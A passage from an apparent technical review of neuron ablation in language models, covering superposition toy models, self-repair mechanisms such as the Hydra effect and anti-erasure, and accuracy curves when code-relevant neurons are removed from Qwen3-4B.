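The reserved neuron's error is the variance of the feature it ignores. The shared neuron makes errors only when both features are active, which happens with probability p², where p is the probability that each feature is active. At p = 0.1, the error is 0.031 for the reserved neuron and 0.003 for the shared one, a difference of about nine times. With these weights, sharing produces the larger error once each feature is active more than about 57% of the time. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained switched abruptly between ignoring a feature, sharing a neuron and reserving one.

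Sharing works here because the ReLU makes negative interference harmless. If only x₁ is active, the readout for x₂ is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. A slightly negative constant b can push small positive interference below zero, so the ReLU removes that too.

How many features a layer stores depends on how later layers read them. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a review of the theory, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) define superposition as features having overlapping directions while a single decoder, meaning a rule for reading features back, can recover each one to within a stated tolerance. For two opposite features in one neuron, a ReLU decoder recovers nearly all of each feature's variance when the features are rare, but no linear decoder recovers more than half.

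### Deleting one of two neurons

Take three features in two neurons, with directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0)

w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2)

w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The triangle is one arrangement found in trained networks. Any two of its feature directions have a dot product of −1/2, so when only one feature is active, its interference with the other two is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. The table shows the three readouts after the ReLU, with b = 0 and the active feature at full strength.

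| Active feature | Both neurons | Without neuron 1 | Without neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.75 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |

Deleting neuron 1 erases feature 1, which lies entirely along that neuron. Features 2 and 3 keep their components along neuron 2, and the readout for each is (√3/2)² = 0.75. Deleting neuron 2 instead leaves feature 1 intact, but features 2 and 3 both become (−1/2, 0), so no later layer can distinguish them.

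Suppose exactly one of the three features is active, each equally often, and the network picks the one with the highest readout, guessing when there is a tie. Its accuracy is 100% with both neurons, 78% without neuron 1 and 67% without neuron 2. Chance is 33%, so removing half the neurons leaves 67% of the above-chance accuracy in the first case and 50% in the second, even though the network has no spare copy of any feature.

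Deleting a neuron lowers a feature's strength by the square of the feature's weight on that neuron. The three losses here add up to 1.5 whichever neuron is deleted, but they are split differently among the features. Rotating all three feature directions together would leave the intact network's output unchanged, because the readouts depend only on the angles between directions. The rotation would change which features a deletion damages, but the total loss would still be 1.5.

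Features in the toy network can rotate freely because the network applies no nonlinear function to its neurons. A transformer's MLP block does apply one, which makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. Elhage and colleagues say that the neurons in such a block form a privileged basis.

### Deleting half of a thousand neurons

Real layers are much wider. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the relevant case as having far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features. An invented example of this kind has n = 1,000 neurons and 10,000 features. Each feature has a random code, with a weight of +1/√n or −1/√n on every neuron. The feature of interest and k = 10 others are each active at strength 1.

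Each neuron contributes (1/√n)² = 1/n to the signal, so the 1,000 neurons together give a signal of 1. The overlap with another active feature is a sum of n terms, each randomly +1/n or −1/n. Its average is zero and its variance is n × 1/n² = 1/n. Ten active features add ten such overlaps, with a total variance of 10/1,000 = 0.01. The typical interference is √0.01 = 0.1, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 1/0.1 = 10.

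If r neurons remain after a deletion, the same sums have only r terms:

signal = r/n

typical interference = √(kr)/n

signal-to-noise ratio = √(r/k)

With 500 neurons left, the signal is 0.5, the interference is √5,000/1,000 ≈ 0.071, and the ratio of signal to interference is √50 ≈ 7.1. The signal falls by half, but the ratio falls by only 29%, because deleting neurons also removes some of the interference.

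| Neurons left | Signal | Typical interference | Signal-to-noise ratio | Chance of misjudging the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.00003% |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.071 | 7.1 | 0.02% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 3.2 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 31% |

The last column assumes that the interference follows a bell curve and that later layers treat a feature as active when its readout is above half the remaining signal. A trained network might not lower this cutoff as the signal shrinks. If the cutoff stays at 0.5 after half the neurons are removed, an active feature's readout falls below it about half the time, and the network misses the feature. Choosing the largest of several readouts avoids this problem, since the deletion shrinks them all by about the same factor.

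Even with an adjusted cutoff, small error rates add up over 10,000 features. The intact network would wrongly mark an absent feature as present on about one input in a hundred. With half the neurons removed, it would do so for about four features per input. Accuracy measured one feature at a time would hardly change.

The calculation also depends on the overlaps having random signs. Ten overlaps of typical size 0.032 usually add up to about 0.1, but they would add up to 0.32 if they all had the same sign. According to Shi and colleagues, a linear decoder that must work for every combination of active features needs a width that grows nearly with the square of the number of active features. Sparse optimization, which looks for a small set of features that would explain the activations, can work with a width roughly proportional to that number.

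### Superposition is not redundancy

The random code survives deletion because it spreads each feature over many neurons, which would protect the features even without superposition. Comparing several ways of using 1,000 neurons after deleting a random 500 would separate the effect of spreading from that of superposition.

| Arrangement | Features stored | After the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| One feature per neuron | 1,000 | 500 intact, 500 gone |
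| Two opposite features per neuron | 2,000 | 1,000 intact, 1,000 gone |
| Two identical neurons per feature | 500 | About 125 intact, 250 at half strength, 125 gone |
| Features spread over all neurons, at right angles | 1,000 | All at half strength, signal-to-noise ratio about 10 |
| Features spread over all neurons, random codes | 10,000 | All at half strength, signal-to-noise ratio about 7.1 |

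Packing two opposite features into each neuron is superposition, but it gives no protection against neuron removal, because deleting a neuron destroys two features instead of one. Duplicated neurons are redundant, but a layer that uses them stores half as many features.

A layer of 1,000 neurons can spread each of 1,000 features over all its neurons without superposition if the features are at right angles. The features don't interfere until neurons are deleted, which disturbs the exact cancellation between their codes. If r of the n neurons remain, each active feature adds interference with a variance of about r(n − r)/n³, which is 0.00025 when half the neurons are deleted. Ten active features then give a typical interference of 0.05, a tenth of the remaining signal. The random code has the same ratio of interference to signal with all its neurons intact.

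Spreading a feature across neurons creates a kind of redundancy, because either half of the neurons can identify the feature when it is active. Superposition uses that redundancy to store more features. Deleting half of the neurons also weakens every feature in the layer, including thousands unrelated to the task being tested.

### Selective damage

If language models used the fully spread random code, every neuron would matter equally to every feature, and removing the top neurons for one task would hurt all other tasks just as much. Han and colleagues found that removing targeted neurons did about ten times as much damage within a domain as outside it, so the features that matter for those tasks can't be spread evenly over all MLP neurons.

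Very selective results from removing the right neurons don't rule out superposition, because highly polysemantic neurons can produce them too. Suppose each of 10,000 features uses a random 50 of 1,000 neurons, with weights of ±1/√50, so that each neuron serves about 500 features. Two features share only 2.5 neurons on average, but each shared neuron carries 20 times as much of the signal as it would if every feature used all 1,000 neurons, so the typical interference is the same. Deleting a random half of the neurons still leaves most features near half strength. Deleting the 50 neurons of one feature erases it and weakens any other feature by 5% on average.

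The grammar results of Kryvosheieva and colleagues look more like what the fully spread code would produce. In the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, overwriting a random 5% of the entries did almost as much harm as overwriting a targeted 5%.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not among MLP neurons. She argues on theoretical grounds that superposition everywhere would produce too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. She also cites one empirical result, in which splitting a model's weights into components yielded fewer active MLP components than neurons. She limits her expectation to well-trained models near full capacity.

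Measurements of single neurons also suggest that features share few neurons at any one moment. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In the invented code with 50 neurons per feature and ten other features active, a neuron serving one active feature would also serve at least one other about 40% of the time. Actual neurons may still serve different features on different inputs, in which case ablating the neurons for one feature can damage others.

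### Features that training drops or hides

Changing how a toy network is trained can change which features it stores. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained networks with 20 neurons and 100 features, partly on inputs altered slightly to increase the error. In one version, 30 features were strong and 70 were weak enough for these alterations to swamp them. Training on the altered inputs made the network drop exactly those 70 at every sparsity level tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 at the two highest levels.

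This network is still in superposition, with 30 features in 20 neurons. The remaining features tend to point in opposite directions, which limits interference. But Elimadi tested resistance to altered inputs, not to deleted neurons, and a network can have one without the other. For example, if two opposite features lie along one neuron, deleting that neuron removes both.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied a network that stores 16 features in four neurons, with features A and B in opposite directions. Removing B's direction leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of A's strength, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between them. The fraction is 0.75 at 120 degrees, as in the three-feature example, and zero at 180 degrees. In 30 such networks, removing B's direction more than doubled the average error on A, from 0.020 to 0.046.

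Opposite pairs also appeared when the directions were learned during training. A and B ended up nearly opposite in 13 of 240 runs with no restriction on their appearing together, and in 116 of 240 under the strongest restriction.

Samanta and colleagues then trained the model to stop outputting B while holding the neurons' incoming weights fixed. They measured detection as the probability that an input containing B gets a higher B output than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. Detection fell from 0.85 to 0.50, but restoring only the constant b for that output brought it back to 0.82. The activations still contained B, and training had mainly pushed its readout below zero, so the ReLU set it to zero.

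Making the output larger was not enough. When the researchers replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, the B output rose, but it rose more for inputs that contained only A. Restoring the constant also no longer helped if the incoming weights trained at the same rate as the output. Detection stayed at 0.50, and the score of a simple classifier reading the neurons directly fell from 0.87 to 0.51, although more flexible classifiers still recovered some information about B.

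Language models may behave similarly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested unlearning methods, which train a model to forget chosen material, and found that most appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. An ablation could also hide knowledge. If it pushes a readout below a fixed cutoff, accuracy collapses even though the surviving neurons still carry most of the information.

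### Whether neurons are the right unit

If a network represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, though researchers often treat them as evidence of it. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways this can happen. Features can be at right angles to one another but rotated away from the neurons, they can have nonlinear representations, or the network can build representations compositionally without separate features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, also notes that neurons can be polysemantic when there are no more features than neurons.

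In October 2026, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers, including himself, had misread the early evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, and had helped find the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition. In that circuit, from the image model InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. When he re-examined the circuit, he found that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons.

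Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with standard improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If superposition were the general response to a shortage of neurons, these networks should have combined unrelated things instead.

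Cammarata's evidence for language models is more preliminary. He separates each neuron into two "poles", its positive and its negative activations, and estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He attributes most apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role broadens during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before it no longer matters.

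Other researchers objected. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized a report in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of leading models' internals, according to the same summary.

Part of the disagreement is over whether to judge a neuron by its inputs or by its output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate it would call it polysemantic because they have little in common, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John". Ablating it would damage the model's answers to both a computer question and a Bible question by removing that shared output.

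Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed Cammarata's essay with ablations on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many smaller MLP blocks, or experts. For every token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also wrote descriptions of neurons, which another model used to predict whether a neuron would fire, with 95% accuracy against random text. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

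The ablation result is weaker evidence against a spread-out code than it may seem, because a model can tolerate losing its weakest activations even if every feature uses every neuron. In the invented network of 1,000 neurons with fully spread random codes, the strongest 65 activations on each input occur where most of the active features push in the same direction. Keeping only these would leave a signal-to-noise ratio between 5 and 6, compared with about 2.5 for 65 random neurons. The ablation result also provides little evidence about removing a fixed list of neurons, because Tigges and colleagues chose a new set for each token.

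The main alternative to studying neurons is to study directions in activation space. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for finding such directions, can score almost as well on several tests when their directions barely move from random starting values. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, questions whether a direction has a fixed meaning. He trained a vector that steers a language model toward four different tasks depending on how strongly it is added. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer toward one task but together steer toward an unrelated one. If such effects are common, halving a feature's strength might change its meaning for later layers, and the signal-to-noise calculation would not apply.

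inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the test by Tigges and colleagues to 23 models with up to 35 billion parameters, measuring how many neurons each model needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The other three families of dense models, which send every token through the same MLP blocks, showed the same pattern. For the model that Tigges and colleagues used, the share was 12% once the study counted an additional expert that is always on and ranked all the neurons together.

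These counts are for preserving nearly all of a model's predictions, so a single narrow task could need far fewer neurons. But a typical ablation list of 2,000 neurons, about the size that Han and colleagues used, would cover less than 1% of the neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token, even if every neuron on the list were among them.

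## Later layers that make up for a removed component

The toy-network calculations assumed that the remaining neurons behave as they did before the removal. In a transformer, this is true of only some of them. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) points out that all the neurons in an MLP block read the same input. Zeroing one changes the block's output but not its input, so the other neurons' activations stay the same. Neurons in earlier layers are also unaffected, but later layers can respond because they read a residual stream that lacks the zeroed neuron's contribution.

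Redundancy is passive when the remaining neurons can produce the answer without changing their outputs. The redundant voting among the six "an" neurons is at least partly passive. In self-repair, later components change their outputs in a way that offsets the loss. Unlike recovery through retraining, this happens within a single forward pass and doesn't change the weights.

### Direct and total effects

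Researchers detect self-repair by measuring a component's effect on a token's logit (its raw score) in two ways. The direct effect is the amount that the component's own output adds to the logit when the model converts the final residual stream into scores. The total effect is how far the logit falls when researchers ablate the component and let every later component respond. If the replacement value adds nothing to the logit,

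self-repair = direct effect − total effect

repaired share = self-repair / direct effect

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an attention head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit. If ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for 0.3, or 60%. A share above 100% means the logit rose after the ablation. A negative share means later components lowered the logit further.

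The result is the repair by later components minus any damage to them from removing the head. Some of these components may depend on the head's output, so the result can understate the repair.

### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of self-repair. It used a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". The researchers replaced the output of one attention layer at the last token with that layer's output on other prompts, then measured how the direct effects of later layers on the model's top token changed.

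In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18. Attention layer 20 then added much more to the top token's logit than it does in the intact model, while the other later attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

Late MLP blocks made up for part of the loss in a different way. In the intact model, many of them lower the top token's logit, and after the ablation they lowered it less. When McGrath and colleagues ablated middle layers, the attention and MLP responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The MLP share grew with the depth of the ablated layer, and for ablations at layer 23 of 32 nearly all of the response came from MLP blocks. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, so the repaired share is not informative there.

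Researchers who earlier found backup attention heads in GPT-2 small suspected that dropout was the cause, since it would encourage backups to develop. But self-repair also occurs in Chinchilla, which Google DeepMind trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require dropout.

McGrath and colleagues describe two simple circuits in which ablating a component leaves the output unchanged. In one, a later component supplies the missing signal. In the other, a later component cancels the signal even in the intact model, so the signal never reaches the output. High accuracy after an ablation could therefore mean that the model was already cancelling the removed component's signal.

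### Two mechanisms found by ablating single heads

Rushing and Nanda ablated one attention head at a time in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, on varied text from The Pile, a large training dataset. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete. It also varied widely between tokens, even for the same head, and sometimes exceeded 100%. For one head in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token did not clearly predict how much ablating the head would change the logit.

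One of the two mechanisms they identified is LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. It divides the stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. (Llama models use a variant called RMSNorm, which has the same effect here.) A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The factor then falls from S to S′, which amplifies everything that remains. If nothing else responds,

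change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit − (S/S′) × direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by (10 × 0.02) − (0.5 × 1.02) = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so a 2% change in scale makes up for 38% of the loss.

The replacement value affects how often this happens. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resampled values, 99% with means and 100% with zeros. Across many layers and models, LayerNorm made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. This figure is rough because Rushing and Nanda had to limit each token's share to between 0 and 100% to keep extreme values from dominating the average. It is a share of the direct effect, although they sometimes describe it as 30% of self-repair.

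The rescaling in the final normalization layer should hardly matter for accuracy. Apart from a constant that some models add, it multiplies every token's logit by the same factor, so it doesn't change their order and can't return the right answer to first place. It can still make an ablation look less harmful when researchers measure logits or KL divergence. Normalization before earlier layers can change the answer, because nonlinear steps follow it.

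The other mechanism, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure, explains why the late MLP blocks respond. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a token's logit and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0. The repaired share is 70%, although no component has taken over the head's function.

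A few neurons can account for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in layer 30 and looked at the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP block. On more than 40% of the selected tokens, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. They don't report how much of the total compensation comes from anti-erasure. Many other neurons change slightly, some adding to the compensation and some reducing it, so the top neurons' shares can add up to more than 100%.

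The neurons involved also vary between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. It would therefore be hard to choose a single set of repairing neurons to ablate along with the head.

### Self-repair after neuron ablation

Later layers could respond to the loss of a neuron as they do to the loss of a head, but the response may not be as strong. A single neuron usually contributes much less than a head, and removing it should barely change the normalization scale. An ablation list that covers many layers, as those of Han and colleagues can, also includes some of the later neurons that might have responded. Ablation fixes their activations, so only the remaining neurons and heads can compensate.

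*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) includes an experiment that ablates whole MLP blocks on the task of completing sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17" with a number above 43. It concludes that the block in layer 2 partly compensates for those in layers 1 and 3. However, layer 2 runs before layer 3, so it can't respond to layer 3's removal. The evidence is a comparison between the damage from ablating two blocks at once and the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. This comparison can show that two blocks overlap in function, but not whether either responds to the other's removal.

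Ahmad and colleagues ran the strongest test on individual neurons, using their true-or-false task on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, they gave one or two "core" neurons the activations those neurons have on the opposite statement, which removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the correct answer.

The researchers then varied the core neurons' dose from +1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (opposite). At each dose, they measured how much individual later components helped or hurt the correct answer. A backup that switches on only when the core fails should stay flat at first and then rise. Instead, the contributions followed nearly straight lines:

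contribution = baseline + slope × dose

Of the 81 later components tested, most of them MLP neurons, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which means they oppose the core's signal. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the components' contributions at two doses in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

According to its fitted line, neuron 7088 in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B lowers the correct answer's lead by about 0.9 when the core neurons are at their normal values, but by only about 0.2 when the core signal is neutral. It raises the lead, by about 0.5, only when the core neurons favor the wrong answer. Removing the core signal therefore mostly reduces the neuron's suppression of the correct answer, much as in anti-erasure. Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general is an existing connection of this kind rather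 than a response to damage.

The evidence for this broad claim is limited to one task and one token position, apart from a check on attention heads in GPT-2 small. The researchers also chose components whose output weights favor or suppress words such as "true" and "lie", so the ratio of suppressing components to supporting ones may not be typical.

The featured backups restored a modest share of the lost preference: 6% to 11% in the instruction-tuned Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, and 11% to 27% in the versions without instruction tuning. By a separate calculation, neuron 7088 alone restored 17% to 25% at a dose of −1, so the size of the effect depends on how it is calculated. If repair is similar after larger neuron ablations, it would account for only a small part of the remaining accuracy.

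### How much of the repair is an artefact

Rushing and Nanda warn that an ablation can put a model into a state that no real input would produce. Some apparent repair may therefore be a side effect of the ablation, as LayerNorm rescaling seems to be. Researchers can check for this by holding the normalization factors, or the suspected backups, at their values from the intact run.

Gong and colleagues did both in GPT-2 small, on sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple. They ablated three heads that copy the correct name to the output. The correct name's lead over the other name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held those eight heads at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57. If the redundancy were passive, this step would not have lowered the lead, because passive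 redundancy doesn't require the backups to change. When they instead held the normalization factors fixed, the backups kept about 80% of their gain in importance, so rescaling can't be the main cause.

Normalization also explains little of what Ahmad and colleagues observed. They calculate that it accounts for at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons they checked. Those neurons went from opposing the correct answer to supporting it, and normalization multiplies a neuron's contribution by a positive number, which can't reverse its sign. They caution that this check covers activations swapped between statements and doesn't extend to deletion, which is more likely to shorten the residual stream.

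Attention can produce a similar side effect, but unlike the final rescaling, this one can preserve the right answer. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so lowering one raises the others. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a head that divides its attention equally between two tokens carrying the same information. If an ablation stops the head from attending to one of them, all the weight moves to the other and the head's output stays the same. A neuron that helps a later head find the first token would then seem unimportant, although no backup has replaced it.

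### Iterative inference

A model never loses a layer in ordinary use, so self-repair is a surprising result of training. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components, which would favor networks that still work without them.

Rushing and Nanda prefer the iterative inference explanation. On this view, the residual stream holds a provisional prediction, and each layer reduces some of its error. Several components can do the same job, and the first one to do it also leaves a signal that the job is done. If an ablation removes that component, the signal is missing and a later component does the job instead. This self-repair would then be a by-product of how the model normally works.

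The backup heads in GPT-2 small fit this account. They sometimes copy names in ordinary text even without ablation. They also start copying names in the test sentences if researchers give them the residual stream that the main heads read. Rushing and Nanda found a head in GPT-2 Medium that contributes less when they add its own output to its input, as if that output were no longer needed.

Later layers may not make up for every removed component. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that attention heads with basic functions, such as attending to the previous token, don't seem to benefit from this self-repair. Some circuits also depend on specialized heads working in a fixed order, so a later layer has little opportunity to take over.

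*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in intact models. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tends to cancel part of the previous layer's output. The outputs of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, and MLP blocks did most of the cancelling. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer's output often pointed in the same direction as the missing one, which restored part of it.

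Iterative inference would predict this cancelling, which resembles the brakes that Ahmad and colleagues describe. But Patrawala and colleagues found none in GPT-2, where self-repair is well documented, so cancelling can't be the only source of self-repair.

Iterative inference also implies that the accuracy a model keeps should depend on the depth of the removed neurons. Many later layers could compensate for neurons removed from the middle of a model, but only the final normalization follows the last MLP block, and it can't change which answer ranks first. Researchers could test this by removing sets of neurons with equal direct effects from different depths and comparing the remaining accuracy.

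## Accuracy at increasing budgets in code and mathematics models

The same model can keep 99% of its accuracy at one ablation budget and less than 2% at a larger one, even with the same ranking and the same test. A researcher who tested only one budget could therefore conclude either that the model hardly needs the removed neurons or that it can't work without them, depending on the budget.

In *RACE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured such a curve in Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They removed between 0.10% and 1.00% of the MLP neurons in every layer and tested how well the model could still write Python programs, using the 164 problems in HumanEval+ and the 378 in MBPP+. An answer counts only if the program works when run. Guessing would almost never produce a working program, so above-chance retention is the share of the original score that remains.

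### Ranking neurons by their part in a layer's output

The attribution scores of Han and colleagues estimate how much a neuron affects the model's answer. Wang and colleagues instead measure how much it contributes to the output of its own MLP block. At each token,

score = a × (w · d)

Here a is the neuron's activation, w is its output weight vector, and d is the block's whole output scaled to length 1. The scores of all the neurons in a block add up to the length of the block's output. Suppose the output is (3, 4), which has length 5, so d is (0.6, 0.8). A neuron that adds (1, 2) scores 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. A neuron that adds (2, −1.5) scores 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, because its contribution is perpendicular to the output and the other neurons cancel it.

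Wang and colleagues averaged these scores over the 98,560 tokens that the model generated while solving the MBPP+ problems. They subtracted an allowance for uncertainty, which lowers the rank of neurons whose contribution varies a lot or changes sign. In each layer, they skipped the neurons that also ranked high on Wikipedia text, chose the highest-ranked of the rest, and set their activations to zero. The scoring needs no gradients, so it takes less compute than another run of the model, while two gradient methods take about 144 times as much as a run.

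The score doesn't measure whether later layers use what a neuron adds. A neuron could rank high without affecting the answer, and only the ablation can rule that out.

### Budgets from 0.10% to 1.00%

| Share of each layer removed | Neurons per layer (about) | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.5% | 82.3% |
| 0.10% | 10 | 82.9% | 75.9% |
| 0.25% | 24 | 75.6% | 64.3% |
| 0.50% | 49 | 40.2% | 59.3% |
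| 0.75% | 73 | 23.2% | 33.9% |
| 1.00% | 97 | 1.2% | 3.2% |

Removing the first 350 or so neurons, counted across all 36 layers, lowers the model's HumanEval+ score by the equivalent of one problem. After 3,500 neurons are removed, the model solves about two of the 164 problems.

HumanEval+ and MBPP+ measure much the same skill, but their accuracy curves differ. At a budget of 0.25%, the model scores 11 points higher on HumanEval+ than on MBPP+, and at 0.50% it scores 19 points lower. HumanEval+ is the fairer test because Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons using the same MBPP+ problems they tested on.

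The sweep has no matched random control, though other tests at the 1.00% budget partly compensate for this. Accuracy fell from 94.4% to 85.4% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and rose from 81.4% to 82.4% on MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test. Removing these neurons therefore harms programming far more than it harms the model in general.

Wang and colleagues also tried other rankings at the same budget, with the same filter for neurons that matter for Wikipedia text.

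| How the neurons were ranked | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 1.2% | 3.2% | 85.4% |
| Average contribution to the block's output | 2.4% | 5.8% | 86.4% |
| Average size of the activation | 12.2% | 11.4% | 88.7% |
| Gradient × activation | 19.5% | 23.8% | 79.2% |
| Average contribution divided by its variability | 84.8% | 83.3% | 93.8% |

Each row shows the result of removing about 3,500 neurons. The first two rows show similar results because, with nearly 100,000 tokens, the allowance for uncertainty is small. The last ranking favours neurons whose contributions are tiny but very steady, and removing them does not lower either programming score. A researcher who had used only that ranking could easily have concluded that the model's programming ability is too spread out or too redundant to damage by removing 1% of its neurons.

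### How far ahead the right token is

On HumanEval+, the first removals reduced accuracy the least, even though Wang and colleagues removed the highest-ranked neurons first. One likely reason is that the correct token often scores well above the alternatives before any neurons are removed, so the model can still choose it after the first removals.

The lead is the gap between the logit of the correct token and the highest logit among the other tokens. Removing a neuron subtracts its contribution from the lead, so the answer changes only when the lost contributions add up to more than the lead. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) proves an exact version of this condition for quantization, which shrinks a model by rounding its weights. The top token stays the same if and only if no other token's logit rises, relative to the top token's, by as much as the original gap between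 the two. Raising or lowering all the logits equally has no effect.

In a hypothetical model, each removed neuron lowers the lead by 0.1. The leads are spread evenly from 0 to 4 in one test and are all within 0.05 of 4 in another.

| Neurons removed | Total loss of lead | Answers flipped, leads from 0 to 4 | Answers flipped, leads near 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 25% | 0% |
| 20 | 2.0 | 50% | 0% |
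| 39 | 3.9 | 97.5% | 0% |
| 41 | 4.1 | 100% | 100% |

In both tests, the neurons are equally important, none can replace another, and no later layer compensates for their removal, yet accuracy falls in a straight line in one test and abruptly in the other. In general, after removals reduce the lead by a total of t, the remaining accuracy is the share of answers that were originally right by more than t. A flat start to the curve can therefore occur simply because few answers had a small lead.

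Wang and colleagues don't report leads for their sweep, so the evidence for this explanation comes from models damaged in other ways. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) measured leads in a model that chooses between options in a single pass. Deleting its top four layers lowered the lead by about 1.3 on average but changed only 0.4% of the decisions. The original lead predicted well which decisions would change. In random pairs of one changed and one unchanged decision, the changed one had the smaller original lead 98% of the time. It was harder to predict how many decisions would change, and a simple linear model predicted 7.6% instead of 0.4%.

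*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found the same pattern in a quantized Llama-2-70B on multiple-choice questions. Answers changed mostly where the original choice had only a small lead over the next option. Right answers had larger leads than wrong ones, so they changed less often, which keeps accuracy steadier than the individual answers.

Damage can change some leads more than others. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) models quantization as random noise added to each lead. The chance of a flip is then 50% for a tie, 16% for a lead as large as the typical noise, and 2.3% for a lead twice that size. The study tested this on reward models, which score other models' answers. In all 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 88.9% of the flips occurred where the lead was less than twice the typical noise. Noise can also correct wrong answers. Quantization changed 6.4% of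 one judge model's decisions, while its accuracy rose by 0.07 points.

In image classifiers, *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) found that small leads in the original model identified the flipped answers only where quantization had preserved overall accuracy, not where it had broken the model. This explanation may also fail at the bottom of the Qwen3-4B curve.

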